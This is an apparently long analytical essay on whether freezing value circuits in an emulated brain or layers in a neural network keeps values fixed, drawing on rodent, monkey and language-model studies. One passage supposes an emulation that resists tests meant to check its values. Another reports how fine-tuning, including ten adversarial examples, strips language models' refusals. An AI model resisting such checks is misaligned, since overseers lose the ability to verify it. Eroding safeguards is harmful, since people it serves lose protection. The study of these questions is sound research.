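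In the lower striatum, dopamine responded to rewards, as expected of δ. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, and hardly responded to the outcome. This movement response shrank over training, but grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, so that the mouse was making a familiar movement in an unfamiliar situation.

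Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that this dopamine signals an action prediction error, which is the difference between what the animal does and what it was expected to do in that situation. A simplified version of the rule for the chosen action is:

h(s, a) ← h(s, a) + η(1 − h(s, a))

The habit of doing action a in situation s has strength h(s, a). The more often the animal does a in s, the stronger that habit becomes, while the habits of the actions not chosen shrink towards 0. The rule does not use reward.

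To test whether the signal drives learning, the team used light to release dopamine in the tail of the striatum as mice chose a side. Over a session, the mice gradually became biased towards that side, although the light did not affect the choice they were making at the time. Releasing dopamine there when the outcome arrived did not produce this bias. The mice also did not come to prefer places where they received the stimulation, which suggests that it did not feel good.

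A mouse that learns only from repetition and starts by guessing left half the time ends up with a habit strength of about 0.5 for each side, so it keeps guessing. When Greenstreet's team simulated a learner with only this rule, it never learned the task. A learner with an actor and critic did learn it, and one that combined them with the repetition rule learned faster.

In the combined model, reward first pushes the learner towards the right answer, and repetition then turns that answer into a habit. If the mouse goes left for high tones 80 percent of the time because it has learned that this earns a reward, the habit's strength rises towards 0.8 and helps make the choice more reliable. As the model predicted, silencing neurons in the tail had no significant effect early in training, and the effects grew consistently only once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65 percent of the time.

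The value-free signal might let engineers freeze the critic partway through training, but not from the start, because something must first get the emulation to take the right action before repeating it can help. After the freeze, the emulation could keep practising, and its habits could become more reliable without further changes to its learned values. Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who led the study, makes a similar point about ordinary habits. He says in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way brain learns* that once someone has a preference for an action, "you can bypass your value-based system".

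A good teacher might also avoid the need for reward at the start of learning. For example, guiding a pupil's hand through the right stroke a hundred times could train the habit without much trial and error. This is speculation, though, and the signal in the mice followed movements they chose to make.

The finding also makes it harder to decide what to freeze. Greenstreet and colleagues regard the tail of the caudate in monkeys as the counterpart of the tail of the striatum in mice. That region in monkeys looked convenient to freeze because its neurons track the stable values of objects. On Greenstreet's account, those stable values are probably more like habits, formed because the animal kept doing what had once been rewarded. Monkeys keep them for more than 100 days without further reward.

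Freezing the tail of the striatum would then block the process that makes skills reliable. When Greenstreet's team destroyed this region in 11 mice before training, the mice learned more slowly than 10 controls and never became as good. Blocking NMDA receptors there also slowed learning but did not affect mice that were already experts.

Leaving the tail plastic has a drawback too, because other laboratories have found that dopamine there responds to threats such as a puff of air or a loud noise, and helps to maintain innate aversions. Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in some of their own mice, and suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the threat and movement signals. If so, engineers could try to mask only one group's effects. Otherwise, speeding up a person's habits might also change what frightens her.

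### Which skills could be isolated

Premise 3 is therefore true of some skills and false of others. The skills below are ranked by how far each could be learned with value circuits frozen. The ranking is an inference from these experiments, mostly on rodents, and nobody has tested it in people.

| Skill | What corrects mistakes | What probably has to change in a candidate value circuit | Prospects |
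|---|---|---|---|
| Timing a blink, steadying the eyes | Sensory error | Nothing known | Good |
| Hearing finer differences in pitch | Repeated listening and feedback | Perhaps connections from the orbitofrontal cortex | Fairly good |
| Typing, cycling | Success and failure at first, then repetition | The striatum, especially early on | Partial |
| Conversation in Mandarin | All of the above, and how listeners react | The striatum, and learned values of what to say to whom | Mixed |
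| Mathematics | Checking results, and a sense of which approach is promising | The critic's estimates, and parts of the prefrontal cortex | Poor for finding proofs, better for remembering them |
| Judging people | How people turn out to behave | The learned values of the people themselves | Very poor |

Physical skills rank fairly high because people stop having to think about them. According to *Reopening Motor Learning Windows*, a 2026 review, the prefrontal cortex and the front of the striatum are heavily involved early in practice, and control later shifts towards sensory and motor regions further back. In monkeys, damage to the front of the striatum impairs learning a new sequence of movements but not performing an old one, while damage further back leaves them unable to perform the old one.

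Something similar happens when people learn to control a computer with their brains. *Augmentation-related brain plasticity* describes patients with epilepsy who learned to control a device that moved in one dimension, using electrodes on the surface of the brain. At first the task activated large parts of the cortex. As the patients improved, activity fell in the prefrontal cortex and some other regions, probably because control was becoming automatic.

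Cycling relies on the prefrontal cortex for the first few weeks of learning and hardly at all afterwards. Engineers could watch for that shift in an emulation and accept some changes to its value circuits during the early lessons. They could not do this for a mathematician, because the problems she works on keep changing, and deciding how to approach an unfamiliar theorem does not become automatic the way multiplication tables do.

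She also gets very little reward from outside. A proof may take her 20 steps, and nothing confirms that she was on the right track until the end. At a factor of 0.45 per step, the signal reaching an action 20 steps back is about one ten-millionth of its original size. During the proof, she relies on a feeling that one line of attack is promising and another is hopeless, and part of learning mathematics is improving that feeling. In reinforcement learning terms, that feeling is V, the critic's estimate, applied to unfinished proofs.

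Abstract skills that use the prefrontal cortex are the hardest case because they keep relying on a region the engineers would like to freeze, their rewards are far apart, and their intermediate steps have no value until the learner has learned to value them. Padoa-Schioppa's suggestion about choosing a job or a spouse implies that the same circuit compares proofs and careers. If so, engineers would have to let the learner come to like certain lemmas without changing which people she likes.

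Some evidence suggests that the problem is smaller than this. The prefrontal cortex is large, and the parts that hold a plan in mind are not the parts marked on Bartra's map. Jeong's mice and Hervig's rats could also still learn with all or part of the orbitofrontal cortex silenced. If mathematics can likewise be learned without the orbitofrontal cortex, the engineers could freeze it with little harm to learning. But rodents choosing between pictures or the arms of a maze find out within seconds whether they chose correctly, so these tasks lack the delayed feedback that makes mathematics hard.

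Factual knowledge is also easier to isolate from value circuits than judgment is. An emulation could probably memorize the reactions in a chemistry textbook with its critic frozen, provided that its hippocampus stayed plastic. Planning a synthesis is more like finding a proof, because the chemist has to judge which of several routes is worth a month of work. An emulation trained this way might know a great deal of chemistry but be bad at choosing what to try.

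Judging people comes last because learned values are part of the skill. When a manager discovers that a charming colleague takes credit for other people's work, she learns a fact about him, and she also stops looking forward to working with him. The fact can be stored in parts of the cortex that the mask leaves plastic, but no longer looking forward to his company is a change in a learned value, which the mask is meant to prevent. With her value circuits frozen, she could accurately describe everything he had done and still feel pleased whenever he offered to help.

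## How values can change while their synapses stay fixed

Freezing works too well in the example of the manager who is still pleased to see her dishonest colleague. That example assumes premise 4, that values stay fixed as long as the synapses in their circuits do. The premise could fail even if engineers found exactly the right circuit and froze every synapse in it. The circuit's neurons could still hold a new value in their firing, which a plasticity mask doesn't restrict, and the regions left plastic could change the signals that the frozen circuit receives.

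### Learning through activity

Here is the café rule again, with v for the estimate, r for the latest cup and a rate of 0.2:

v ← v + 0.2(r − v)

So far the estimate has been something like the strength of a synapse, but it could also be the firing rate of a group of neurons that excite one another just enough to hold whatever rate they last reached. When a reward arrives, one fixed connection adds 0.2r to that rate and another subtracts 0.2v. If the rate starts at 0.50 and the next three cups score 1, 1 and 0, it moves to 0.60, 0.68 and then 0.544. The neurons have learned something about the café without any synapse changing. The 0.2 is now the strength of a connection, not a learning rate, so setting the mask to 0 doesn't affect it.

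In simulations, slow changes to the connections of a recurrent network (one whose neurons feed back on each other) can let it keep adapting after those connections stop changing. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, or learning how to learn from reward. Jane Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the prefrontal cortex learns in roughly this way.

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, looked for it in mice. Each mouse, with its head held still, licked left or right to choose between two waterspouts. On each trial the better spout had a 60 percent chance of being loaded with water and the worse one 10 percent, or 52.5 and 17.5 percent in other blocks. The probabilities changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials, so a mouse had to keep revising its estimate of each side within a session, and it got better at this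 over weeks of sessions.

To block plasticity, the team used a virus to make neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex produce a light-activated inhibitor of CaMKII, an enzyme that synapses need for most lasting strengthening. The light prevented new strengthening but left earlier strengthening in place, and the neurons kept firing normally. This is about as close as anyone has come to a mask of 0 in a living animal.

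Five mice got the light for three seconds after every choice, throughout 30 training sessions. Five control mice from the same litters lacked the inhibitor. The two groups did equally well for the first five sessions. After that the treated mice fell behind, and were still behind in the last ten sessions. Plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex therefore helps mice learn the task efficiently.

The team trained five other mice without the light until they were experts, then switched it on in every second session. The light made no detectable difference. Even with this form of plasticity blocked, the experts still used their recent rewards to choose between the two sides.

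They did need the region's activity. When Hattori's team silenced the orbitofrontal cortex of six trained mice on about 13 percent of trials, past rewards largely stopped influencing the next choice. (Jeong's mice in the T-maze had coped without this region, so its importance seems to vary with the task.)

### How far the mouse result goes

Hattori and colleagues caution that their light does not block forms of plasticity that work without CaMKII, such as brief changes in how much neurotransmitter a synapse releases. The expert mice may have relied on those. An engineer could freeze them too, but an emulation that depended on them would then stop updating.

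The light also reached only one region, so synapses in the striatum or elsewhere could still have changed. In the silencing experiment, the influence of past rewards largely came back on the trials after a silenced one. If the running estimate had existed only in the firing of the orbitofrontal cortex, silencing it should have erased the estimate, so the estimate probably survived in another region or in synapses. With five mice, a small effect of the light could also easily have been missed.

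The evidence from artificial networks is cleaner because the programmer controls when their connections change. Hattori's team trained networks on the same task and updated their connections only between sessions of 500 trials. The networks still tracked the better side within a session, so they must have done it through activity. Their units had no built-in memory gates, which some earlier models relied on and which have no known counterpart in the brain.

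So learning with fixed synapses is possible, but we don't yet know how much of it brains do. It is hard to tell from behaviour whether a brain stores the worth of each option in synapses or in persistent firing. In 2024, Pereira-Obilinovic, Hou and colleagues built a model of each kind in *Brain mechanism of foraging*. Both reproduced a mouse's choices on a similar two-spout task about as well as standard models do.

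If a jolt of current disrupts the synaptic model's neurons between trials, their firing returns to where it was, because the synapses still hold the value. In the activity-based model, the same jolt can change the value permanently. That model's wiring must also be tuned so that the neurons excite one another by exactly the right amount. If each time step preserves 99 percent of the firing, about 37 percent is left after 100 steps, while at 101 percent the firing grows to 2.7 times its original level.

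Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues therefore consider synapses the more robust candidate. Their activity-based model also requires a separate reward prediction error for each action, delivered to just the right neurons, and they know of no evidence that dopamine works that way. If they are right, freezing synapses would preserve more of a person's learned values than the results from expert mice suggest.

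Because of this fine tuning, if engineers copied every connection with an error of 1 percent, the emulation might preserve the values held in synapses while the values held in neural activity faded or grew uncontrollably within seconds.

### How long such a value lasts

Brains may use both kinds of storage and switch between them. *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, a recent manuscript by Lee, Hennig and colleagues, describes mice that smelled two odours, one followed by water and the other by nothing. The rule never changed for some mice, while for others the odours swapped outcomes halfway through every session. The researchers judged how much a mouse valued an odour by how much it licked before any water came.

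At first, the mice's licking to a newly rewarded odour rose with a time constant of about 80 trials. After 12 days of daily swaps, the time constant in expert mice was about 2.4 trials. But mice trained on the swaps forgot quickly, starting each day by licking for both odours, and even a 300-second pause within a session reduced their performance to chance. Mice trained on the unchanging rule still knew it after eight days without practice.

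Lee's team then blocked CaMKII in the part of the amygdala that links cues to outcomes. This reduced learning in mice on their first day with the unchanging rule but didn't affect mice that were expert at the swaps. Silencing the same region's activity did make the experts worse. Lee and colleagues conclude that the region stores stable values in its synapses and frequently changing ones in its activity. Plasticity in another region could still be updating the values, with the amygdala passing on the result. The rapid forgetting makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out, because some synaptic changes also fade within minutes.

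| | Value of an odour that never changes | Value of an odour that keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| Time constant of a rise in value | About 80 trials | About 2.4 trials |
| Time constant of a fall in value | About 52 trials | About 8 trials |
| After a day's break | Intact | Gone |
| With amygdala plasticity blocked | Learned less well | Updated as before |

This is mostly reassuring for people worried about value drift. Someone's devotion to her children survives a night's sleep and a general anaesthetic, so it can't exist only as ongoing neural activity. No experiment has shown an animal acquiring a lasting value while all its synapses stayed fixed. The expert mice kept a procedure from day to day for working out values quickly, presumably stored in their synapses. Freezing those synapses would preserve the procedure but still let the values it produces vary.

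The manager whose value circuits are frozen might therefore stop liking her colleague during an afternoon of bad meetings and be pleased to see him again the next morning.

But she would still have her hippocampus, which the engineers have to leave plastic if she is to learn anything. When she sees him in the morning, she remembers the meetings. Remembering them sends signals into the frozen circuit, and within seconds its activity could return to where it was at the end of the afternoon. If this happens every morning, her dislike lasts as long as her memory of the meetings, even though no frozen synapse has changed. The mice had no such reminder, because the odour at the start of a session didn't indicate which rule was in force.

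### A fixed reader with a changing input

Suppose the frozen circuit values a situation by weighting its inputs and adding them up:

value = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here x is the situation, φ(x) is the pattern of activity that represents it and that the circuit takes as input, and w is the set of synaptic strengths that the mask freezes. Learning in the rest of the brain still changes φ.

Suppose a woman's value circuit has only two inputs, one active for things that help people and the other for things that deceive them, with w = (1, −1). She represents a lie as (0.1, 0.9), so its value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and she dislikes lying. She then trains as a negotiator and spends months on cases in which a bluff closes a deal that suits everybody. Her representation of a lie shifts to (0.5, 0.5). The frozen circuit now returns 0, so lying no longer bothers her, although an engineer who checked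 the circuit would find every synapse unchanged.

The direction of the shift matters more than its size. Each of her inputs moved by 0.4, one up and the other down. If both had gone up by 0.4, to (0.5, 1.3), the value would still be −0.8. A circuit with thousands of inputs has many directions that leave the value unchanged. A random shift across n inputs typically changes the value by 1/√n of the most that a shift of that size could change it. With 10,000 inputs, that is 1 percent.

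But learning isn't random. A negotiator practises noticing what a bluff and a favour have in common, and her circuit relies on telling them apart. Studying organic chemistry would probably change her representation of lies less, although nobody has measured such an effect in a person.

The plastic regions can also change how much effect the frozen synapses have. Many neurons have a gain, which multiplies their response to an input, and other neurons can raise or lower it. If the gain on her second input falls to 0.2 while the representation stays at (0.1, 0.9), the value of a lie becomes 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.08. *Adaptive behavior with stable synapses* (Capone and Falorsi) describes networks designed to learn entirely this way. The activity of one network stores what would normally be changes in connection strength, and applies those changes by adjusting the gain of neurons in a second network.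 In simulations, this was enough to steer a virtual ant. The paper compares the method to how a language model adapts to the text it is given while its parameters stay fixed.

### Representations that drift by themselves

The negotiator's representation of a lie changed because she learned something. Representations also change when an animal isn't learning anything new, which neuroscientists call representational drift.

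Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, followed 379 neurons in the smell cortex of six mice for 32 days. Every eight days the mice smelled the same four or eight odours. The researchers trained a simple program to identify the odour from the neurons' firing on the first day, then tested it on later days. By day 32 its accuracy was close to chance. Only 2.8 percent of the neurons had kept stable responses. Each odour still activated about as many neurons as before, but they were different neurons.

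That program reads with fixed weights. Suppose a value circuit also read odours from the same neurons with fixed weights, and the new part of the pattern each week was unrelated to those weights. Once the pattern had rotated by 60 degrees, the circuit's response would average half its original size, because cos 60° = 0.5. At 90 degrees, the average response would be zero. The animal would gradually stop caring about odours it had loved, rather than come to hate them.

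Schoonover and colleagues trained real mice to associate an odour with electric shocks. The mice kept fleeing from it throughout the experiment, even though its representation in the smell cortex drifted about as fast as those of harmless odours (1.2 degrees a day against 1.0). Either the circuits that receive input from the smell cortex kept adjusting, or the mice recognized the odour some other way. The second is quite possible, because *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that responses in the olfactory bulb, one step closer to the nose, stay relatively stable for months.

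Drift also varies within the cortex. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) reports that in the mouse visual cortex, responses to moving stripes stay stable for weeks while responses to natural films change considerably. *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* found that over five days, the codes for a mouse's location and a trial's outcome were more stable than the code for which way the mouse chose to go. Nobody knows where a human representation of lying would fall in this range, though lying is closer in complexity to a natural film than to moving stripes.

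The most useful measurements for the proposal come from *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020), which analysed recordings from the parietal cortex of mice that had already mastered a virtual maze and kept running it daily. Over 30 days, 80 percent of the neurons with a clear preferred place in the maze changed it. Rule's team then modelled a single downstream neuron that computes a weighted sum of a few hundred of these inputs, as in the w·φ(x) formula. On the day its weights were set, its estimate of a mouse's position was off by about 47 centimetres on average, compared with about 150 for guessing. The further the test was from that day, the larger the error.

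Rule's team also found that one fixed set of weights could work fairly well across all the days, better than if the drift had been random. This is the most encouraging result for freezing in the literature on drift. But the team chose those weights using recordings from every day, and even those weights did worse than ones fitted afresh each day. Engineers who freeze a circuit on the first day get the weights the brain has then, and brains may never have needed weights that work without adjustment.

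Plasticity restored the lost accuracy. A reader whose weights could change by roughly 12 to 25 percent per session did about as well as one fitted each day. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) shows that a reader could exploit the abrupt jumps by a few neurons in which drift often occurs, but again only if the reader can adjust.

So the mask could cause the change it is supposed to prevent. In an ordinary brain, a value may stay the same partly because the synapses that read it keep adjusting as their inputs change. If engineers set the mask to 0 for those synapses, they can no longer adjust, and the value changes as the inputs drift.

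Raising plasticity elsewhere would probably speed up this drift. Suppose drift is a random walk caused by synaptic changes, and the mask makes every step five times as large. The distance a random walk covers grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the same drift would take one twenty-fifth of the time, and Schoonover's 32 days would become about 31 hours. If drift moved steadily in one direction instead, they would become about six days. Real drift fits neither description exactly, and some of the synaptic changes might cancel out, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem.

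### When feedback protects the reading

Plastic regions might instead learn to send a frozen circuit the signals it needs. The best evidence that a brain can do this is a study of monkeys that moved a cursor with their brains.

Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, recorded from the motor cortex of two macaques as they moved a cursor by hand, and used the recordings to build a decoder that turns neural firing into cursor movement. They then kept the decoder fixed while the monkeys steered using only the firing of 15 neurons in one animal and 10 in the other. The cursor wandered at first, but its path straightened with daily practice. In the longest experiment, which lasted 19 days, performance levelled off after day 8. From then on, the monkey could steer accurately from the first minutes of each session, and 14 of the 15 neurons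 showed no significant change in the movement direction for which they fired most.

The decoder corresponds to the frozen value circuit, and the motor cortex to the plastic regions around it. The motor cortex adapted to the fixed decoder and then remained stable. The monkeys even learned decoders whose weights the researchers had randomly shuffled. According to *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces*, one monkey also learned a second decoder without getting worse at the first.

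In a commentary on the study, Lebedev (2017) finds the learning very convincing but the explanation less so. The decoder makes each neuron push the cursor in a particular direction, so a neuron can appear to prefer that direction even if its firing is meaningless. He also thinks the monkeys may have been pressing against their arm restraints. Neither objection changes the fact that the monkeys succeeded at the task, which is the result the proposal relies on.

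The monkeys practised every day, which may help explain why their neurons were so much steadier than those of the mice in Schoonover's odour study. When the mice smelled an odour daily, its representation drifted at 0.4 degrees a day, less than half the rate for unfamiliar odours. Once the daily exposure stopped, it drifted as fast as the representations of unfamiliar odours.

More importantly, the monkeys could see every cursor miss within seconds. The target was on the screen and did not depend on the decoder. A frozen value circuit can get similar feedback in some cases. If drift makes the circuit return a low value for soup but the emulation eats some anyway, innate circuits respond to the taste. The mismatch could then train the cortex to represent soup so that the frozen synapses produce the right value.

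This works only if the region that produces the representation is plastic and the error reaches it. But Koralek's rodents needed working NMDA receptors in the striatum to learn to control a tone with their motor cortex. If monkeys and people learn to use a fixed decoder in the same way, freezing the striatum would disable the process that could have kept the cortex aligned with the striatum.

Feedback also pulls the reading towards whatever the feedback favours, which may not be what the person used to value. Suppose the negotiator's clients reward her lies, and the reward is worth r = 0.8. Her synapses are frozen, so the error can only change the representation. A simple rule is:

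φ ← φ + 0.25(r − w·φ)w

The first lie has a value of −0.8, so the error is 1.6 and the representation moves from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.5, 0.5). The second lie moves it to (0.7, 0.3) and the third to (0.8, 0.2), which has a value of 0.6. After three rewarded lies, her dislike of lying has become a liking, although w is still (1, −1). A real brain would need many more lies, and it's unclear how well brains can send errors back in the right direction. But the monkeys' cortex learned to produce the patterns that earned rewards through a fixed decoder, and the same ability would let an emulation learn new values while its value circuit stayed frozen.

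So the same process keeps the taste of soup accurate and corrupts the negotiator. It protects a value when the consequences of acting on a wrong reading are quick, frequent and bad by the standards the person started with. Innate pleasures and pains mostly meet that condition, as long as the emulation's simulated body still supplies them. Some moral values might meet it too, if the emulation is surrounded by old friends who object when it behaves badly.

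Experience does little to correct many endorsed values. If a woman promised her dying father that she would look after his brother, nothing corrects her when the promise starts to matter less to her. A lie that nobody discovers has no bad consequences for the liar. Someone who would never betray a friend never finds out what happens when she does, so experience doesn't correct her representation of betrayal, which gets little practice beyond novels and gossip. The values that people hold most firmly tend to rule out things they don't do, so feedback is weakest where an emulation's friends would most want it.

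### New beliefs and an unchanged value

A new belief can also change how a person acts on a value without changing the value itself, as it did for the convert who gave up wine. Such a change need not count as value drift. A man who thinks it wrong to hurt anything that feels pain stops eating crab when a zoology course convinces him that crabs feel pain. Even before the course, he would have said that he should stop if he came to believe this.

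Harder cases arise when a new belief implies that the thing a value was about doesn't exist. Peter de Blanc described this problem for artificial agents in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's goal can refer to objects in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model without those objects, its goal no longer determines what it should do. He called this an ontological crisis (an ontology is a list of the kinds of things that exist).

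An emulated woman would run into one almost immediately. All her life she has wanted to survive, and her model of the world has contained only one of her, either alive or dead. Say she values being alive at 1 and being dead at −1. Then the engineers fork her to compare a copy with raised plasticity to one without it. Her new model has four possibilities, because each copy can be alive or dead, and there are several ways to extend her old values to them.

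| What she takes survival to mean | Both copies run | Only she runs | Only the other runs | Neither runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one copy runs | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| This copy runs | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Every copy runs | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

As long as there was only one of her, all three rows led to the same answer, so her past experience could not have shaped her frozen synapses to favor one. Which row she adopts depends on what she comes to believe about personal identity, and she forms those beliefs in cortex that the engineers left plastic.

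An ordinary person in a crisis like this would also develop new feelings about the new concepts, slowly and partly by trial and error. Freezing interferes with this because neurons that come to represent "my other copy" connect to the frozen circuit with the strengths they already had, which came from earlier use or from chance. She might feel nothing about her copy, or feel something unrelated to anything she cares about, and repeated experience could not adjust those synapses. She could still reason her way to a view, but it could affect her only through representations that the frozen circuit already responds to, such as "sister" or "recording".

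The engineers can't settle the matter by asking the copy they saved before the lessons. The crab-eater's earlier self could give a clear answer once somebody described the new fact to him. The saved copy of this woman has the old model, in which the question has no answer, and explaining the new model to her puts her in the same crisis. She might then choose a different row than her enhanced copy does, even though the synapses in their value circuits are identical.

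If she takes survival to mean that at least one copy runs, she'll let the engineers delete her after an experiment goes badly, as long as another copy continues. If she takes it to mean that every copy runs, she'll regard each deletion as a killing and try to stop the tests meant to show whether her values had changed.

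## What freezing layers preserves in artificial networks

We can't test premise 4, that values stay fixed if the synapses encoding them do, on an emulated person because nobody has one. But AI researchers often freeze part of an artificial network, train the rest, and check whether the network still behaves as before.

### How freezing works in a layered network

An artificial network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a weight that is comparable to the strength of a synapse. In most networks, the units form layers. The first layer receives the input, such as a picture or a sentence. Each layer passes its results to the next, and the last produces the answer.

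To train the network, a program gives it an example and measures how wrong its answer is. This measure is the loss, L. The program then works backwards from the answer to calculate how much L would rise if each weight rose slightly. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient, and the method of calculating it is backpropagation. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

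w ← w − m · η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the gradient for the weight w, η is the learning rate and m is the mask, as in the rule for synapses. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network on a narrower set of data. To freeze a layer during fine-tuning, engineers set m to 0 for all its weights.

Suppose a network has three layers of one unit each, with weights a, b and c, and its output is the input multiplied by all three weights. An input of 1 represents a harmful request, and a positive output is a refusal. With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1, the output is 2, so the network refuses. An engineer then freezes b to protect the refusal, and somebody trains the network to output −2 for the same request.

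If only the first layer can learn, and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for a is (2 + 2) × c × b = 8. At η = 0.1, the first step takes a from 1 to 0.2. After ten steps the output is −1.98, so the network no longer refuses. The frozen weight is still 2, but its input is now about −1 instead of 1. If only the third layer can learn, the frozen layer still produces 2, but c turns it into −2, and the network also stops refusing.

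The frozen weight, b, even helps to train a. The error must pass back through the frozen layer to reach the one before it, so the gradient for a contains b. The same thing happened to the negotiator whose clients rewarded her lies.

Only freezing every layer from the input up to some point guarantees that the frozen layers will always respond to the same network input in the same way. A frozen band in the middle may respond differently, because the unfrozen layers before it can change what it receives. Even when freezing starts at the input, later layers can still learn to use the frozen layers' output differently.

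### Which layers have to change

The standard early experiment on freezing showed that it matters where the frozen layers end. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues trained an eight-layer network to sort photographs into 500 categories, which it did correctly 62.5 percent of the time. They then froze its first few layers, reset the others to random weights, and retrained the reset layers on the same photographs.

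Yosinski and colleagues copied the early layers of a trained network, froze them, and retrained the later layers on the same task. Performance did not drop when they froze only the first layer or the first two. When they froze the first four or five, the network never fully recovered, even though the retrained layers could in principle have returned to their old weights. It did recover when the copied layers could also learn. The researchers concluded that neighbouring layers in the middle had adapted to each other in ways that the retrained layers could not relearn alone.

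Retraining the unfrozen layers from random weights is harsher than the proposal, in which an emulation's plastic regions would start with everything they had already learned. Still, the result suggests that a border between frozen and plastic regions drawn for anatomical reasons could separate parts that work only as a pair.

The same team also tried layers from a network trained on 500 other categories. The first two layers, which mostly detect edges and patches of colour, worked almost as well as the network's own. Later layers were more specific to the categories they had learned.

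The layers that need to change also depend on what is new. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, fine-tuned one block of layers at a time in networks that recognize images:

| What changed | Example | Best block to train |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Blurred or noisy pictures | The first |
| The subtypes within a category | Different kinds of vegetable | A middle one |
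| The right answer for the same picture | Swapped labels | The last |

Training the right block alone usually beat training the whole network, by an average of almost 3 percentage points on corrupted pictures. Freezing the other blocks helps because it prevents the network from overwriting useful things it learned earlier, which tends to happen when new examples are few. The advantage shrank as the number of examples grew, so it would probably matter less for an emulation with years of lessons ahead of it.

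By analogy, learning to hear Mandarin tones is mostly a change of input, and engineers might confine it to early sensory regions. A person who comes to feel differently about the same act has changed their response to the same input, which is the kind of change the mask is supposed to block. But a medical student who stops feeling sick at the sight of an open abdomen has also changed their response to the same input, so a mask that freezes the last stage would block both changes.

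### Keeping a language model's refusals

The experiments closest to the proposal involve language models. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and customers then fine-tune them for their own purposes. A customer who wants a model to learn more about finance while still refusing harmful requests has much the same aim as an emulation that wants to learn chemistry and stay honest.

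Fine-tuning can easily weaken a model's refusals, even when nobody is trying to make it less safe. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), Li, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on 1,000 randomly chosen examples from an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. The share of unsafe answers on one safety test rose from 3.5 to 18.5 percent. With examples from another ordinary collection, it rose to 51 percent.

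Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by freezing layers. They first compared each layer's activity for harmful and ordinary questions in four small chat models released in 2023 and 2024. The activity was similar in the early layers but diverged across a band of middle layers. It did not diverge in versions of three of the models from before refusal training, so that training had apparently created the difference.

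A difference in activity is only a correlation, so the team also multiplied the weights of various bands of layers by a factor slightly above or below 1. They then counted how often each model refused harmless questions that sounded alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. They called the band with the largest effect the safety layers. In Llama 3, it covered seven of 32 layers.

Then they fine-tuned the models on harmless conversations, with different parts frozen, and gave them 520 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of these requests that each model answered.

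| Model | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | All earlier layers frozen | All later layers frozen | Scattered neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 5.8 | 44.4 | 9.6 | 59.4 | 37.3 | 43.7 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 1.4 | 10.6 | 2.9 | 33.7 | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| Gemma (2B) | 3.3 | 18.3 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 17.7 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.8 | 40.0 | 7.1 | 34.0 | 35.1 | 38.5 |

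The best result for the proposal in the research on networks came from freezing the right band of layers. This preserved most of the refusals, and the models learned the new material about as well as when nothing was frozen. The number of frozen layers can't explain the result, since freezing the 19 later layers of Llama 3 preserved far fewer refusals than freezing the seven safety layers.

The last column is discouraging for engineers who hope to select individual synapses to freeze. Earlier researchers had identified the scattered neurons as critical to safety, but freezing them made almost no difference. Li and colleagues suspect that some of them had more to do with understanding language than with refusing.

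The protection also depended on the training data. After training on 1,000 ordinary examples and 50 harmful ones, Llama 2 answered 7.9 percent of harmful requests with its safety layers frozen and 26.0 percent with nothing frozen. With 200 harmful examples, the figures were 68.3 and 93.5 percent.

### The same frozen layers, two results

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 on ten examples designed to undo its refusals. With no layers frozen, the model then gave unsafe answers to 99.80 percent of harmful requests. Freezing the three layers nearest the input reduced this to 79.61 percent, and freezing the nearest six reduced it to 1.15 percent.

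Li's team froze the same six layers in Llama 2, but the model was still willing to answer 33.7 percent of harmful requests after training on 1,000 harmless conversations. After training on 4,000 examples in which every answer began by agreeing to help, it was willing to answer 71.0 percent. Zheng's team also froze the table that converts words into numbers for the first layer, which may have helped, but the training data differed far more between the two studies. An engineer who had seen only the result from Zheng's team would have concluded that freezing six layers preserves refusal, though the team says it isn't offering freezing as a defence.

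The team also found that the model hadn't forgotten how to refuse. After ten more examples of refusals, it again refused about 99 percent of harmful requests. To see what had happened, the team ran a more controlled test. They trained a network on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

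However, the network still stored the facts and had only lost the means of using them. When the team retrained it on questions about half of the original people, it could also answer questions about the other half. This method recovered 96 percent accuracy even at the end of training on the new people. Similarly, the patient EVR could still reason about moral dilemmas after his brain damage but didn't act on that reasoning.

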